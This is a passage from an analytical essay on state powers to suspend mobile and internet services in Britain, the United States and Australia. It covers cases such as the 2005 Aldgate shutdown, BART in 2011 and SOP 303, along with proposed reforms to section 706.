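On 7 July 2005 suicide bombers killed 52 people on three Underground trains and a bus in London. The mobile networks jammed as people rang to check on friends and relatives. According to a London Assembly review, O2 connected 11 million calls that day instead of the usual 7 million, and many other calls failed. The congestion also hampered the emergency services, because many of their managers relied on ordinary mobile phones.

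The networks had a system for this problem, called Access Overload Control (ACCOLC), which closes an area's masts to every phone except those enabled in advance. The Gold Coordinating Group, made up of the senior commanders running the response and chaired by the Metropolitan Police, decided whether to use it. The group considered it at its first meeting, at 10.30 am, and the London Ambulance Service asked for it around Aldgate station, near one of the bombed trains. The group refused because it feared public panic and did not know whether the right people were carrying enabled phones. Any rescuer without one would have lost the few calls that were still getting through.

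At noon the City of London Police, a separate force that covers the financial district, asked O2 for the same thing. O2 ran the checks the Cabinet Office had set, which did not include calling the Gold group, and closed its network to the public within a kilometre of the station. The network reopened at 4.45 pm. O2 estimated that several hundred thousand calls failed, and possibly more than a million.

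Section 132 had been fully in force for a year and a half, but only a minister can use it, and the police got the shutdown without one. The Assembly's account refers to Cabinet Office procedures and the chain of command but cites no statute. It describes the police as making a request in one passage and as instructing O2 in another.

James Hart, who led the City force, told the Assembly that the officer responsible had not known of the Gold group's refusal. He also said the shutdown had helped, because it let an inspector at the Royal London Hospital and staff at the force's casualty bureau communicate again. The timing weakens his case a little, since rescuers had cleared Aldgate of casualties almost two hours before noon. BBC News' *7 July phone shutdown criticised* (2006) quotes Sir Ian Blair, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, as saying, "I don't think it was appropriate, I don't think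 it helped." Blair added that the shutdown was reversed as soon as it was discovered. If that is right, the commanders took most of the afternoon to learn that a network was down around one of their own sites.

The Assembly's members also nearly missed the shutdown. In November 2005 they asked the emergency services whether ACCOLC had been activated anywhere in London, and heard only about the Gold group's refusal. BBC News' *Phone network shutdown over bombs* (2005) reports that the shutdown came to light the next month, although the Metropolitan Police had denied it. The officials who gave the wrong answer may well have been sincere, because they knew what their own chain of command had decided and the request had bypassed it. This is a reason to be careful with official assurances that a power has never been used, even from people who ought to know.

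The Assembly declined to say whether the shutdown was right. It recommended that phone companies check any future request with the Gold group, and that the services make sure their senior officers carried enabled phones. Neither recommendation would have required a minister's approval or a legal order. The government has since replaced ACCOLC with a similar scheme.

### Wi-Fi on the Underground

In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, announced that it would disrupt London's trains. On 17 April the British Transport Police had the public Wi-Fi switched off in some Underground stations. They told Computer Weekly that they wanted "to prevent and deter serious disruption" and would review the decision during the day. The Wi-Fi was off for 16 hours, according to the Internet Society's *Internet suspended in Greater London, United Kingdom*.

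The organisations involved seem to have disagreed about who had ordered what. The police said they had "taken the decision". Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, said it had acted on "a request" from them. Virgin Media, which provided the Wi-Fi, said the police had "instructed" the switch-off and that it had to comply, according to a report reproduced in techyes' *London underground tube wi fi down shut off protests extinction rebellion*. According to the same report, it was unclear what procedure the police had to follow, though an appendix to Virgin Media's agreement with TfL set out how to carry out orders from the police or security agencies to cut the service temporarily. Virgin Media's duty to obey was therefore probably contractual, and may have been owed to TfL rather than to the police.

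The shutdown was mild for a network suspension, since anyone who walked up to the street could use mobile data. But deep stations had almost no mobile signal at the time, so Wi-Fi was the only connection there. The shutdown did little to stop the protest. Activists climbed onto a train at Canary Wharf on the Docklands Light Railway, where most stations are above ground and have mobile coverage.

The police acted informally but hardly in secret. Police Professional's *Police disable underground wi-fi to disrupt protesters* reported that passengers noticed the loss of Wi-Fi during the morning rush hour and that TfL then confirmed the cause. *Police shut down tube wifi in response to protests* (2019), a statement by the British civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch, called the measure disproportionate and said authorities usually took such steps only in response to terrorism.

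### Ministers' secret directions

Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 is a better test of the view, because senior ministers held this power as well as the one in section 132. It let a Secretary of State direct a provider, or Ofcom, to do or not do a particular thing in the interests of national security or relations with another country. The minister had to consult the recipient first and believe the direction was proportionate. He also had to lay a copy before Parliament, unless he thought disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or someone's commercial interests. He could forbid the recipient to reveal the direction. With the Treasury's approval, he could also compensate a provider for its losses, which section 132 does not provide for.

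Under that wording, a minister could probably have ordered a network to close and kept the order secret, even if the closure was obvious, but there is no sign that one did. Most of the directions that IOCCO counted in 2016 were for bulk data collection, which required the networks to keep running. They prove that ministers gave phone companies secret orders that could stay hidden for years, but not that these orders made section 132 unnecessary.

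In October 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, ruled that the bulk collection had breached the right to privacy for as long as it was secret, until the government first admitted it in November 2015. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 repealed section 94 and created national security notices. A minister can give one only with the approval of a judicial commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, and the recipient may not disclose it without permission. A notice can require steps for dealing with an emergency, so it might in principle require a suspension, though no such use is public.

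### The Huawei directions

The government has been much more open about designated vendor directions, the power it used against Huawei. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets a minister designate a supplier as a security concern and then restrict how British providers use its equipment. The minister must judge the direction to be necessary for national security and its requirements to be proportionate. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 10 per cent of its turnover.

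Michelle Donelan, then the digital secretary, gave the direction to 35 providers on 13 October 2022. They had to remove Huawei equipment from the core of their networks, which routes traffic and controls access, by the end of 2023. They have until the end of 2027 to remove it from their 5G networks altogether. Unlike the shutdowns, the direction has no end date and was not meant to interrupt service.

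Ministers announced the 2027 deadline in July 2020, more than a year before Parliament passed the Act, and the large operators planned around it. The government therefore secured some compliance just by announcing the policy, and the direction later made it binding.

A minister could in theory have used section 132 to restrict the services of any provider that relied on Huawei. That would have harmed customers, when the aim was to replace the equipment and keep the service. Ministers did use a narrower order where the older power might technically have applied. But the narrower order suited a slow problem better, and the case is weak evidence of what ministers would do in an emergency that lasts a night.

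### From the New York tunnels to SOP 303

The New York tunnel shutdown that prompted SOP 303 began on the day of the London bombings, and service was still off on Monday 11 July, according to a news-agency report that Ferguson (2005) copied to a mailing list for network engineers (*Cell phone links disabled in New York tunnels*). Officials gave no specific reason. Mayor Michael Bloomberg doubted that the move "makes the most sense" (OODA Loop, *Cell phone service disabled in New York tunnels*). No proclamation under section 706 preceded the shutdown. Since the authorities did not warn the carriers, whoever switched the service off presumably controlled the equipment in the tunnels.

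Federal officials then held a teleconference on how to make such decisions in future, and in August the presidential advisory committee NSTAC set up a task force. In January 2006 it recommended a simple process in which the government would speak "with one voice" and send carriers authenticated decisions. The industry objected more to the confusion than to the idea of a shutdown. SOP 303 met that complaint two months later by having the National Coordinating Center question whoever requests a shutdown and pass authenticated decisions to the carriers.

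SOP 303's purpose clause does not make clear whether a carrier could refuse, but a government official described the procedure in a sworn statement as a "unified voluntary process", according to *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2015), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On that description, SOP 303 is an organised way of making an informal request. It relies on existing relationships, since more than 60 companies and 11 federal agencies routinely share information through the Center, according to *National Coordinating Center for Communications*, a page from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

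This is the closest either country has to a ready substitute for a suspension power. It needs no proclamation, no President and no published order, and on paper it can reach a whole metropolitan area. Bankston (2012), a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, objected that no court is involved at any stage. He also argued that shutting down mobile service is never the right choice, even in an emergency. That goes too far, since a bomb wired to a phone is at least a plausible exception. His objection about the courts is stronger, because the only known check before a shutdown is a set of questions from the National Coordinating Center, which is part of the executive.

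### BART's shutdown of August 2011

On 3 July 2011 an officer of the San Francisco transit system, BART, shot and killed Charles Hill, a homeless man who the officer said had attacked him with a knife. A protest on 11 July disrupted several stations, and activists planned another for 11 August. That day BART cut off underground mobile service at four stations for three hours, according to EPIC. BART's own police gave the order, according to the American Civil Liberties Union. BART said the organisers planned to use phones to coordinate their disruption and to tell one another where its police were.

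BART could cut mobile service in its stations because it controlled the power supply to the equipment there. It did not claim there was a bomb or cite anything like a presidential proclamation. Demonstrators returned to the stations on 15 August to protest the shutdown.

Digital-rights and media groups quickly asked the FCC to rule that BART had broken the law. Next TV's *Public Knowledge Asks FCC to Clarify BART Cell Phone Service Shutdown* reports that the groups accepted that BART had no duty to provide mobile service, but argued that it could not lawfully interfere once licensed carriers were offering it. They argued that a local body that wanted an interruption would have to go to the state's regulator or the FCC first. Their *Emergency Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (Center for Democracy & Technology) warned that, without a ruling, other local authorities would treat such shutdowns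 as legitimate.

The FCC did not rule. After BART adopted a policy limiting future shutdowns to "extraordinary circumstances", FCC chairman Julius Genachowski praised the step and promised guidance, according to Next TV's *FCC to Provide Guidance on Cell Phone Service Interruptions*. On 1 March 2012 the FCC's *Commission Seeks Comment on Certain Wireless Service Interruptions* (2012) opened an inquiry into when, if ever, a public agency should interrupt mobile service. Genachowski said any interruption "must meet a very high bar", as quoted in Next TV's *FCC Seeks Comment on Intentional Wireless Service Interruptions*.

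The replies help to explain why informal requests work. The big wireless companies were willing to shut down service on certain conditions, according to an article by Matthew Lasar that the Grendel Report (2012) reposted. The rights groups objected to voluntary shutdowns as much as to compulsory ones, and told the FCC in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Wireless Shutdown Comments* that both threaten public safety. Their later *Wireless Shutdown Reply Comments*, also from the Center, argues that SOP 303 itself fails constitutional standards for free speech.

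According to Next TV's *FCC Warned About Cellphone Interruption Guidance*, they doubted that the FCC could write rules without encouraging more shutdowns, but thought that leaving the matter to state and local officials would only cause uncertainty. They wanted the FCC to declare interruptions "extremely disfavored" instead. The inquiry is not known to have produced any rules or ruling. However, a 2013 California law generally requires a public body to get a court order before interrupting communications to protect public safety. In an extreme emergency, officials can act first if they go to court promptly afterwards.

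### EPIC v. Department of Homeland Security

EPIC had asked DHS for the text of SOP 303, the questions used to decide whether a shutdown is necessary, and any instructions for carrying one out. DHS's first search found nothing, and EPIC appealed. A second search found one document, a September 2009 version of SOP 303, and DHS withheld almost all of it. EPIC had already sued in February 2013.

DHS relied on an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for law-enforcement records whose release could endanger "any individual". It argued that someone who knew the verification methods could impersonate an authorised official, stop or reverse a shutdown, and then set off a bomb by phone. In November 2013 a district judge ruled for EPIC because DHS had not identified with any precision who would be in danger. He gave DHS 30 days to release the document but suspended the order so that DHS could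 appeal.

On 10 February 2015 the appeal judges reversed his decision. They held that "any individual" is not limited to identified people, so DHS did not have to name those who might be near a bomb. They ruled that it could withhold "much if not all" of SOP 303 and sent the case back to the district court to decide whether any part could safely be released. DHS published a little more of the text that July. EPIC argued in its unsuccessful petition to the Supreme Court that the ruling would let agencies hide any record they said concerned security procedures.

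DHS's argument is strong for phone numbers and passwords. It has some force for the questions, since an impostor who had read them could prepare the answers. It is much weaker for the standard itself, which sets how serious a threat must be and what alternatives the requester must have ruled out. Publishing that would tell a bomber little he could use. The case settled only whether the public could read SOP 303, so no judge had to decide whether a shutdown under the procedure would be lawful.

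### What officials gain and lose

The clearest advantage of a request is speed. O2's network around Aldgate closed at about the time the police asked, because the company already had a procedure for checking the request. A section 132 suspension formally needs only two directions, but someone has to reach the minister, draft both directions and decide which masts to name. Requests can also be more precise. Section 132 has no provision for suspending service by area, whereas police and transport officials have shut down one network within a kilometre of Aldgate and mobile service at four stations on one transit system.

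Cooperation is a more mixed advantage of informal methods. It worked at Aldgate, where O2's engineers knew what to do, and SOP 303 depends on it. But the informal shutdowns in the New York tunnels and at BART weren't cooperative. The New York authorities acted without the carriers' knowledge, and BART used its control of the stations without asking anyone.

When the authorities make an informal request instead of using section 132, what is lost is mainly a legal test and someone accountable for the decision. Section 132 also gives the provider a direction it can appeal against. After a request, the provider can say that the police told it to act, and the police can say that they only asked. People cut off by a police request could still bring a claim under the Human Rights Act, but they would first have to find out who made the request.

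The formal powers are not much more open, though. Ministers need not publish a section 132 direction. BART's shutdown led to an FCC inquiry, a new BART policy and a state law, which is more scrutiny than the British statute guarantees. But these followed publicity about the shutdown, and the public did not learn what had happened at Aldgate until almost five months later.

### How far a request could reach

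The cases differ in almost everything except scale.

| Case | What was affected | Duration | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2005 | Mobile service in four road tunnels | At least four days | Service outside the tunnels |
| Aldgate, 2005 | O2's network within a kilometre | Nearly five hours | Other networks, though congested, and enabled phones |
| BART, 2011 | Mobile service in four stations | Three hours | Service at street level |
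| London Underground, 2019 | Public Wi-Fi in some stations | 16 hours | Mobile networks above ground |
| Section 94 | Data and services at selected providers | Years in some cases | The networks themselves |
| Huawei, 2022 | Equipment at 35 providers | No end date | All services, as intended |

None of these cut off a whole city, let alone a country. SOP 303 could in theory cover a city, but there is no public record of anyone using it for that. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 would have been an obvious occasion. Early reports that officials had shut down the mobile networks there were wrong; the networks were overloaded.

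A larger shutdown would be much harder to obtain by request. Every provider in the area would have to agree, which in a national shutdown could mean thousands of companies. A British provider also has regulatory duties to keep its service available, including emergency calls, and contracts with its customers. If it switched off a national network voluntarily, it might face fines and claims, and a police request would be a poor defence. Under a section 132 direction, by contrast, it would commit an offence by continuing the service. The provider's lawyers would therefore probably insist on a binding order for anything large. A provider that agrees to stop, like an AI company that pauses training voluntarily, can also change its mind.

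The American mobile market is more concentrated, so a handful of carriers could in principle cut off most of the country's mobile phones if asked. They would have similar worries about liability, and the conditions they put to the FCC suggest limits to their willingness. They also run only part of the internet, and home broadband would stay on.

The English riots of 2011 are evidence against this view at an intermediate scale. If a request were an easy substitute for an order, the police could have asked Twitter to shut down even though they had no power to order it. When ministers did make requests to the companies, they got something much narrower than a shutdown.

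Most of those behind the local shutdowns, including the City of London Police, the British Transport Police and BART, had no authority under section 132 or section 706, so they were not choosing between a request and a statutory order. Quieter means may well explain why police forces have not pressed ministers to use section 132 for a bomb threat at a single station, but they do not explain why no minister has used the power in a larger emergency, when a request would probably not have been enough.

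## The view that an unused power is still dangerous

Whichever explanation of the disuse is right, it describes only the people who have held office so far, and their successors will have the same powers. In English law, an Act does not lapse because nobody uses it. In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the US Supreme Court also rejected the idea that laws lapse through disuse, and allowed the prosecution of a Washington restaurant for refusing to serve Black customers. The local laws dated from the 1870s, and officials had ignored them for decades.

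Presidents have revived old powers. In March 2025 Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans he accused of belonging to a gang. Earlier Presidents had used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. The same year he imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that no President had used for tariffs before. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not allow them, about a year after the first ones took effect. In GBH's *how a century old law could be used to assert presidential* (2025), Matthew Conaty said that misuse of section 706 had been "wholly speculative" when he began studying it, but the deportations made it seem less so.

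### How a President might misuse section 706

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under Barack Obama, described the danger during the 2020 election campaign in Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*. He imagined Trump shutting down the internet after announcing a foreign attack on the election, or after losing and declaring an emergency over "fraudulent" postal votes. Wheeler expected little help from the courts, which are slow and can act only once something has happened. He thought a divided Congress was very unlikely to act, and any bill would have needed Trump's signature.

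Wheeler made the power sound broader than it is. He wrote that a President could close telephone and internet networks in the interest of national security, but for wire networks section 706 also requires the President to proclaim a war or a threat of war. A dispute over postal votes would not meet that condition, though an alleged foreign attack might.

There is no public sign that Trump tried any of this in 2020. Wheeler's later Brookings article, *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* (2024), repeats a *Time* magazine report that national security staff had worked to keep Trump from learning how far his emergency powers might reach. If that report is true, the powers went unused in his first term partly because of a few officials, and a later President may have different ones.

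Frederick Joyce, writing in JURIST, worried that a President could warn mobile companies not to carry "negative news" or risk having their networks closed. If the companies gave in, section 706 would still count as unused. Joyce was less worried about an actual shutdown, and wondered why a President who talks to his followers online would want to cut them off. The First Amendment forbids officials to suppress speech by threatening private companies, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), but a company has to be willing to sue to enforce that rule.

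Conaty is concerned about subsection (a), the wartime power to give some messages priority. In his article for CERL, he argues that a President could use it to degrade online platforms he considered hostile, or to slow the data centres behind them. People would notice this less than a shutdown, since they would assume a slow website was badly run. But on a network with spare capacity, giving one stream of traffic priority hardly delays the rest. The power would do serious harm only when networks were crowded, or if a President read "priority" as permission to slow whatever he chose. The power also applies only to carriers, which for now do not include internet access companies.

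The word "war" would not restrain the President much. Conaty found no case that settles when a war begins or ends for the purposes of subsection (a), and attacks on computer networks make this even less clear. In a 1929 hearing on an earlier version of the Act, Senator Clarence Dill asked how the power would apply in peacetime. The general testifying replied only that one would have to weigh both sides carefully.

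Judges might still stop a President who stretched the old wording. Executive Functions points to the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court requires clear authority from Congress for powers of great economic and political significance. Section 706 explicitly covers closing stations, so the doctrine would probably help a mobile operator less than the owner of a data centre the President had closed. The newsletter also argues that Trump's record of unproven claims about elections would weaken his case in court. Trump would meet less resistance within the government, because he has ordered that his reading of the law is final for the executive branch.

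### Orders drafted in advance

Presidential emergency action documents are orders that officials prepare in advance for a President to sign in a crisis. They date from Dwight Eisenhower's administration, which was planning for nuclear war. According to *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022), from the Brennan Center, a law institute in New York, none has leaked and no President has put one into effect. Official reports from the 1960s indicate that the early versions let the President detain "dangerous persons", censor the news and stop foreign travel.

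Records of a review that George W. Bush's staff began in 2004 link the emergency action documents to communications. His presidential library gave the Brennan Center more than 500 pages of these records and withheld another 6,000. The released pages show that at least one existing emergency action document was meant to put section 706 into effect, and suggest that Bush's staff added three more on it. By 2008 there were 56 emergency action documents on all subjects. An official of the National Security Council, which advises the President, wrote by hand that the section was "very broad" and reached beyond the carriers that the FCC regulates. The text of the 56 documents remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them would close a network or merely give official calls priority.

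Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at DHS and a prominent critic of Trump, writes in Defiance News' *Trump thinks he has 'doomsday' powers to steal votes* that declassified records contain hints of an internet kill switch. The Bush records support a link to section 706 but do not show what the orders would do. The Nation's *The Shadowy Powers that Trump Could Use to End American Democracy* calls the documents extra-constitutional, while Wheeler describes them as a collection of powers that Congress has authorised. Both descriptions are too simple, because some early drafts relied on powers that Presidents claimed to hold under the Constitution alone, whereas an order under section 706 would rest on a statute. In either case, drafting an order does not give a President any new power.

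Having orders drafted in advance saves an American President time, whereas a British minister using section 132 would probably have to improvise. Mark Harvey, a former National Security Council official who once looked after the American documents, told Taylor they were like "Mad Libs", the game in which players fill in the blanks in a ready-made text. Conaty told GBH that every President, including Obama and Trump in his first term, had kept section 706 in the plans for maintaining government through a disaster. One barrier that may hold back a British minister is therefore probably lower for an American President. An order that lawyers drafted in advance might also be more careful than one written overnight, but Congress has had no chance to check. The Brennan Center found no sign that Bush's staff told Congress about the review.

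### Eshoo's bill to narrow the power

In October 2020 Representatives Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, introduced a bill that would have kept section 706 but made it much harder to use. The *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020) would have let the President act only against an imminent and specific threat to human life or national security. His order would have had to be narrowly tailored to that threat and be the least restrictive way of meeting it. This test is close to the strictest that American judges apply to limits on speech, and it would have covered priority orders as well as closures.

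Within 12 hours of acting, the President would have to send written notice to the four party leaders in Congress and to senior officials, including every FCC commissioner. The notice would have to identify the emergency, the area, the types of network and everyone who had received an order, and explain why the order met the test. It would become public when the 48-hour period described below began, except for classified passages and any that had to stay secret to protect life. Those passages would have to be published within 180 days.

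If the President sent no notice, his order would lapse after 12 hours. If he sent one, the order would lapse 48 hours after the third of the four leaders received it, unless Congress passed a law approving the order. Approval would need three-fifths of the members of each chamber, including at least a quarter of the minority party's members. The 48-hour count would pause while the President decided whether to sign the law. The four leaders could extend the deadline only if a chamber was away and could not reconvene in time, and all four agreed that the threat justified the order. Once an order had lapsed, the President could not issue a similar one without a new law or a completely separate emergency.

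The bill's compensation rules are less generous than its sponsors suggested. According to a summary from Rep. Anna Eshoo's office, *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, providers and their customers would receive fair payment for losses from any action under section 706. The bill itself would pay providers only when the government uses or controls their networks, as current law does. If the government closed a network, it would pay the provider for the harm to customers. The provider would have 60 days to pass that money on and could not charge anyone for reconnection. A provider ordered to shut down would therefore still have no claim under the section for its own lost income. Disputes over the amount would be handled as they are now.

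The bill would also protect a company from liability for obeying an order, but only if the President had acted lawfully and the company restored service as soon as it reasonably could. The first condition would give the company's lawyers a reason to question a doubtful order before the company carried it out.

Other checks would come from outside the White House. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would have to report within 90 days of any order. Each FCC commissioner could send Congress an independent analysis of the President's reasons, but commissioners may now be warier of doing so because the President can presumably remove them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the President can remove members of independent agencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Internet Dispersed Power. The Supreme Court is Concentrating It* (2026).

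Groups that often disagree supported the bill. The digital-rights group Access Now welcomed the limits it proposed in *Shutting down the internet shouldn't be so easy*. Paul Rosenzweig of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "an excellent effort" in *Reps. Eshoo and Griffith Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Limit Presidential Powers*. But the House referred it to two committees less than two weeks before the 2020 election, and it died there (LegiScan, *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act of 2020*, 2020).

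### Paul's bill to repeal it

A month earlier, Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, had introduced a much shorter bill with two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Gary Peters. The U.S. Senate's *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020* (2020) would delete subsections (c) to (g). It has no notices, votes or time limits because the President would no longer have a closing power to limit. Paul argued, as quoted in Reason's *Rand Paul, Tulsi Gabbard, Thomas Massie, Ron Wyden Join Forces*, that no President of either party should have "the sole power" to shut down or take over communications in an emergency.

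The article describes the bill as revoking section 706, but the bill would have kept the priority power in subsection (a), the power to send troops in (b) and the criminal penalties in (h), so the abuse that worries Conaty would still have been possible. The bill would have removed the compensation rule in (e), along with the takeovers that the rule covers. Neither version left committee, according to LegiScan's *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020* (2020) and its entry for the House version.

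The two bills drew so little attention that Conaty overlooked them in 2025. He told GBH that he knew of no movement for reform and that nobody had really re-examined the section since Congress debated an internet kill switch 10 or 15 years earlier.

### Whether anyone would miss the power

Eshoo herself rejected repeal and chose to add strict checks to the power. In *Introduction of the Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, Eshoo (2020) based this choice on two precedents: Congress had let Abraham Lincoln take over the telegraph lines in the Civil War, and Wilson had made similar takeovers in the First World War. She said historians could argue about whether those actions were justified. In a one-page summary, the Office of Rep. Anna Eshoo concedes that a President might need such authority one day, especially as everyday devices become more connected.

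That concession is reasonable, but it covers fewer emergencies than it seems to. If attackers were taking over cars or medical devices through a mobile network, the operator would probably want to cut them off too. For a small area, officials could use SOP 303, which does not depend on section 706. The government would need the power if a provider refused, or if the shutdown was too large to arrange by request.

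Congress could pass a new law, but probably not in time, since a cyber attack could be over in a night. After Pearl Harbor, Congress took seven weeks to give Roosevelt power over wire communications, although almost nobody opposed it.

Repeal has one clear legal advantage over Eshoo's bill. Under Justice Jackson's test in the steel case, a President is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. If Congress had deliberately taken the power away, a President who closed a network would have great difficulty defending himself in court. Under Eshoo's bill, he would start with Congress's authority and could lose it two days later. But repeal would not make a shutdown impossible. Wilson censored the wires in 1917 with no statute that covered them.

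### Expiry dates, votes and reports

An expiry date protects people from a long shutdown more than from a short one. A President who closed mobile networks in a few cities on polling day would have done the damage before his notice to Congress was due, let alone before the 48 hours ran out. Only a judge or an unwilling provider could stop him in time. Still, the limit would do little to hinder officials in the kind of emergency that has led them to cut service, since most known local shutdowns ended within a day.

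A President can also keep using emergency powers if Congress does nothing. David Frum, a former speechwriter for George W. Bush, explained why on a podcast in November 2026, according to Raw Story's *Trump sitting on emergency powers to 'take over the internet'* (2026). Congress used to give Presidents emergency powers and keep a veto over their use. The Supreme Court's *Chadha* ruling ended the veto but left Presidents with the powers, including some meant for harmless purposes, such as using radio stations to direct people to safety in a hurricane. Congress now has to pass a law to stop a President, and the President can veto it. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

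Under Eshoo's bill, by contrast, an order would end unless Congress approved it. The bill's weakness is its high threshold for approval, which would let a little over two-fifths of either chamber end a justified shutdown. In a bitterly divided Congress, some members might vote against the President whatever the evidence. Requiring only a simple majority would reduce that risk, but it would also let a President whose party controlled Congress keep a network closed with that party's votes alone.

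Britain's 2011 debate was about giving ministers more power, and there is no widely known bill to narrow section 132. A reform could borrow the seven-day approval rule from the Civil Contingencies Act. A British government usually has a majority in the Commons, so a vote there would restrain it less than Eshoo's rule would restrain a President. The Lords, where no party has a majority, might be harder to persuade.

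Conaty suggests adding legal definitions, including one that ties "war" in subsection (a) to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits how long a President can keep troops in combat without approval from Congress. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that he also wants strict time limits on government control of communications. Eshoo's bill leaves "war" undefined and relies on its test of an imminent and specific threat. That test may work better, because a President can more easily call a conflict a war than show that closing a particular network would save lives.

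Reporting duties do the least to prevent misuse, but they are the hardest to object to. Telling Congress within 12 hours doesn't delay a shutdown, and the 180-day rule addresses most of the worry about secrecy. Senator Ed Markey's REIGN Act, which the Brennan Center supports, would extend reporting to unsigned orders by requiring the President to show Congress the emergency action documents. Requiring every section 132 direction to be reported within days would be a small change to British law, and would make it easy to check a claim that ministers had never used the power.

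## Testing the explanations in Australia, Canada and India

The four explanations for why suspension powers go unused are based largely on what happened in Britain and the United States, so this section tests them against evidence from Australia, Canada and India. Australian ministers have been able to stop a telecoms service on security grounds since the 1990s, and the government now has to report each year whether they did. Canadian ministers gained a comparable power only in June 2026. Indian officials suspend networks dozens of times a year.

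### What each explanation predicts

If sound judgement explains the disuse, officials in other democracies who know the harm a shutdown does should also hold back, and should leave some record of having considered one. They should suspend networks only in grave emergencies. If barriers explain it, shutdowns should be more common where the legal test is looser and the procedure is better established, and officials who face a strict test should complain about it or try to loosen it. If governments get what they want by quieter means, formal orders should be rare and informal dealings with providers frequent, and those dealings should achieve something an order could have achieved.

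The view that an unused power is still dangerous does not predict how often officials will use one. But if the view is right, officials in a democracy could come to use a power with ordinary wording routinely, and there should be a country where this has happened.

### Australia's power to stop a service

For two decades, section 581 of the Telecommunications Act 1997 let Australia's Attorney-General, after consulting the Prime Minister and the communications minister, direct a carrier to stop supplying a service if its use or supply was "prejudicial to security". In 2017 Parliament passed a wider set of security rules for telecoms companies (Federal Register of Legislation, 2017), which moved the power to section 315A. By the time the new rules took effect in September 2018, the power belonged to the Home Affairs Minister. The minister also gained a milder power, under section 315B, to make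 a company do or stop doing a particular thing, but only after trying in good faith to negotiate.

The Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications Sector Security Reforms 2018–19 Annual Report* describes section 315A as a last-resort power, for cases so serious that "the entire service needs to cease operating". The minister could not use either section without an adverse security assessment from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, and the company could ask a tribunal to review that assessment.

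"Security" in these sections covers threats such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference, so it is narrower than "public safety" in Britain's section 132. A minister would have had trouble using these sections to quieten a riot like London's in 2011.

In 2024 Parliament moved the power again, to section 30EF of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (the SOCI Act), which covers essential services such as electricity, water and telecoms. The Governor-General's proclamation, *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), brought it into force on 4 April 2025. The amending Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) still requires an adverse security assessment. A direction must apply to a service generally, not to particular customers, and must give the company a reasonable time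 to comply. A company that disobeys faces a civil penalty. One that complies in good faith cannot be sued for damages, whereas Ofcom can make a British provider compensate its customers.

Section 30EF also seems to have dropped a safeguard. Section 315A required the minister to consult the Prime Minister and the communications minister, and section 30EF does not.

These terms make the power poorly suited to a bomb threat in one suburb. A direction that must cover a service generally may not be able to switch it off in one place, and "a reasonable time" is hard to reconcile with an emergency measured in minutes. The power suits cases where the provider itself has become the danger, perhaps because a foreign government controls it. Such cases are rare, which is probably the simplest reason the power has not been used.

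### What the Australian counts show

The minister gave no directions under section 315A or 315B in the year to June 2019, according to the department's report for that year. The department's *Telecommunications Sector Security Reforms 2020–21 Annual Report* also records none for the year to June 2021. These reports are better evidence of non-use than anything public about section 132, because the department would have handled any direction, was legally required to report on them, and named the section and the period. But each report covers a single year, and none covers the two decades when the power was in section 581. No use of the power during those decades is publicly known.

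The same report for 2018–19 describes how the government dealt with security risks without issuing directions. Companies had to notify the government of planned changes that might weaken their security, such as buying equipment from a new supplier. They sent 34 notifications. The government identified some risk in 28 and recommended ways to reduce it, found no risk in one, and had not yet answered the other five. Officials also took part in about 53 discussions with industry and eight workshops on carrying out the recommended changes.

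Some of this work had no formal basis. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications Sector Security Reforms 2019–20 Annual Report*, officials also examined changes that companies had decided they did not need to notify. These often took at least as much technical analysis as the notified ones, and the department welcomed the increase.

The most important result came before the new powers were in force. On 23 August 2018 the government gave the carriers guidance on 5G security. Ministers warned that a carrier might fail in its duty to protect its networks if it used suppliers likely to be subject to a foreign government's directions, and Huawei announced the same day that Australia had banned it. The government had shut a major supplier out of the country's 5G networks without directing anyone. It could do so partly because the carriers knew that the duty, and a power to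 enforce it, would take effect within four weeks.

This fits the quieter-means explanation better than anything in the British record, because the advice came from the same government that could have given the order. It has the same limit as Britain's Huawei directions, though. Officials had months to talk to the carriers about equipment, so the counts don't show what they would do if they had only an hour.

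Australian police have a quieter but narrow option in such emergencies. The 2024 reform left in place section 315 of the Telecommunications Act, headed "Suspension of supply of carriage service in an emergency" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023). A senior officer can ask a provider to suspend a service used by someone who has, for example, made an imminent threat to kill. The provider may agree, which disconnects that person but leaves the network running. After the Cronulla riots of December 2005, which people had organised partly by text message, the state of New South Wales similarly gave police emergency powers that included seizing individual mobile phones.

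### Australia's last-resort powers over critical infrastructure

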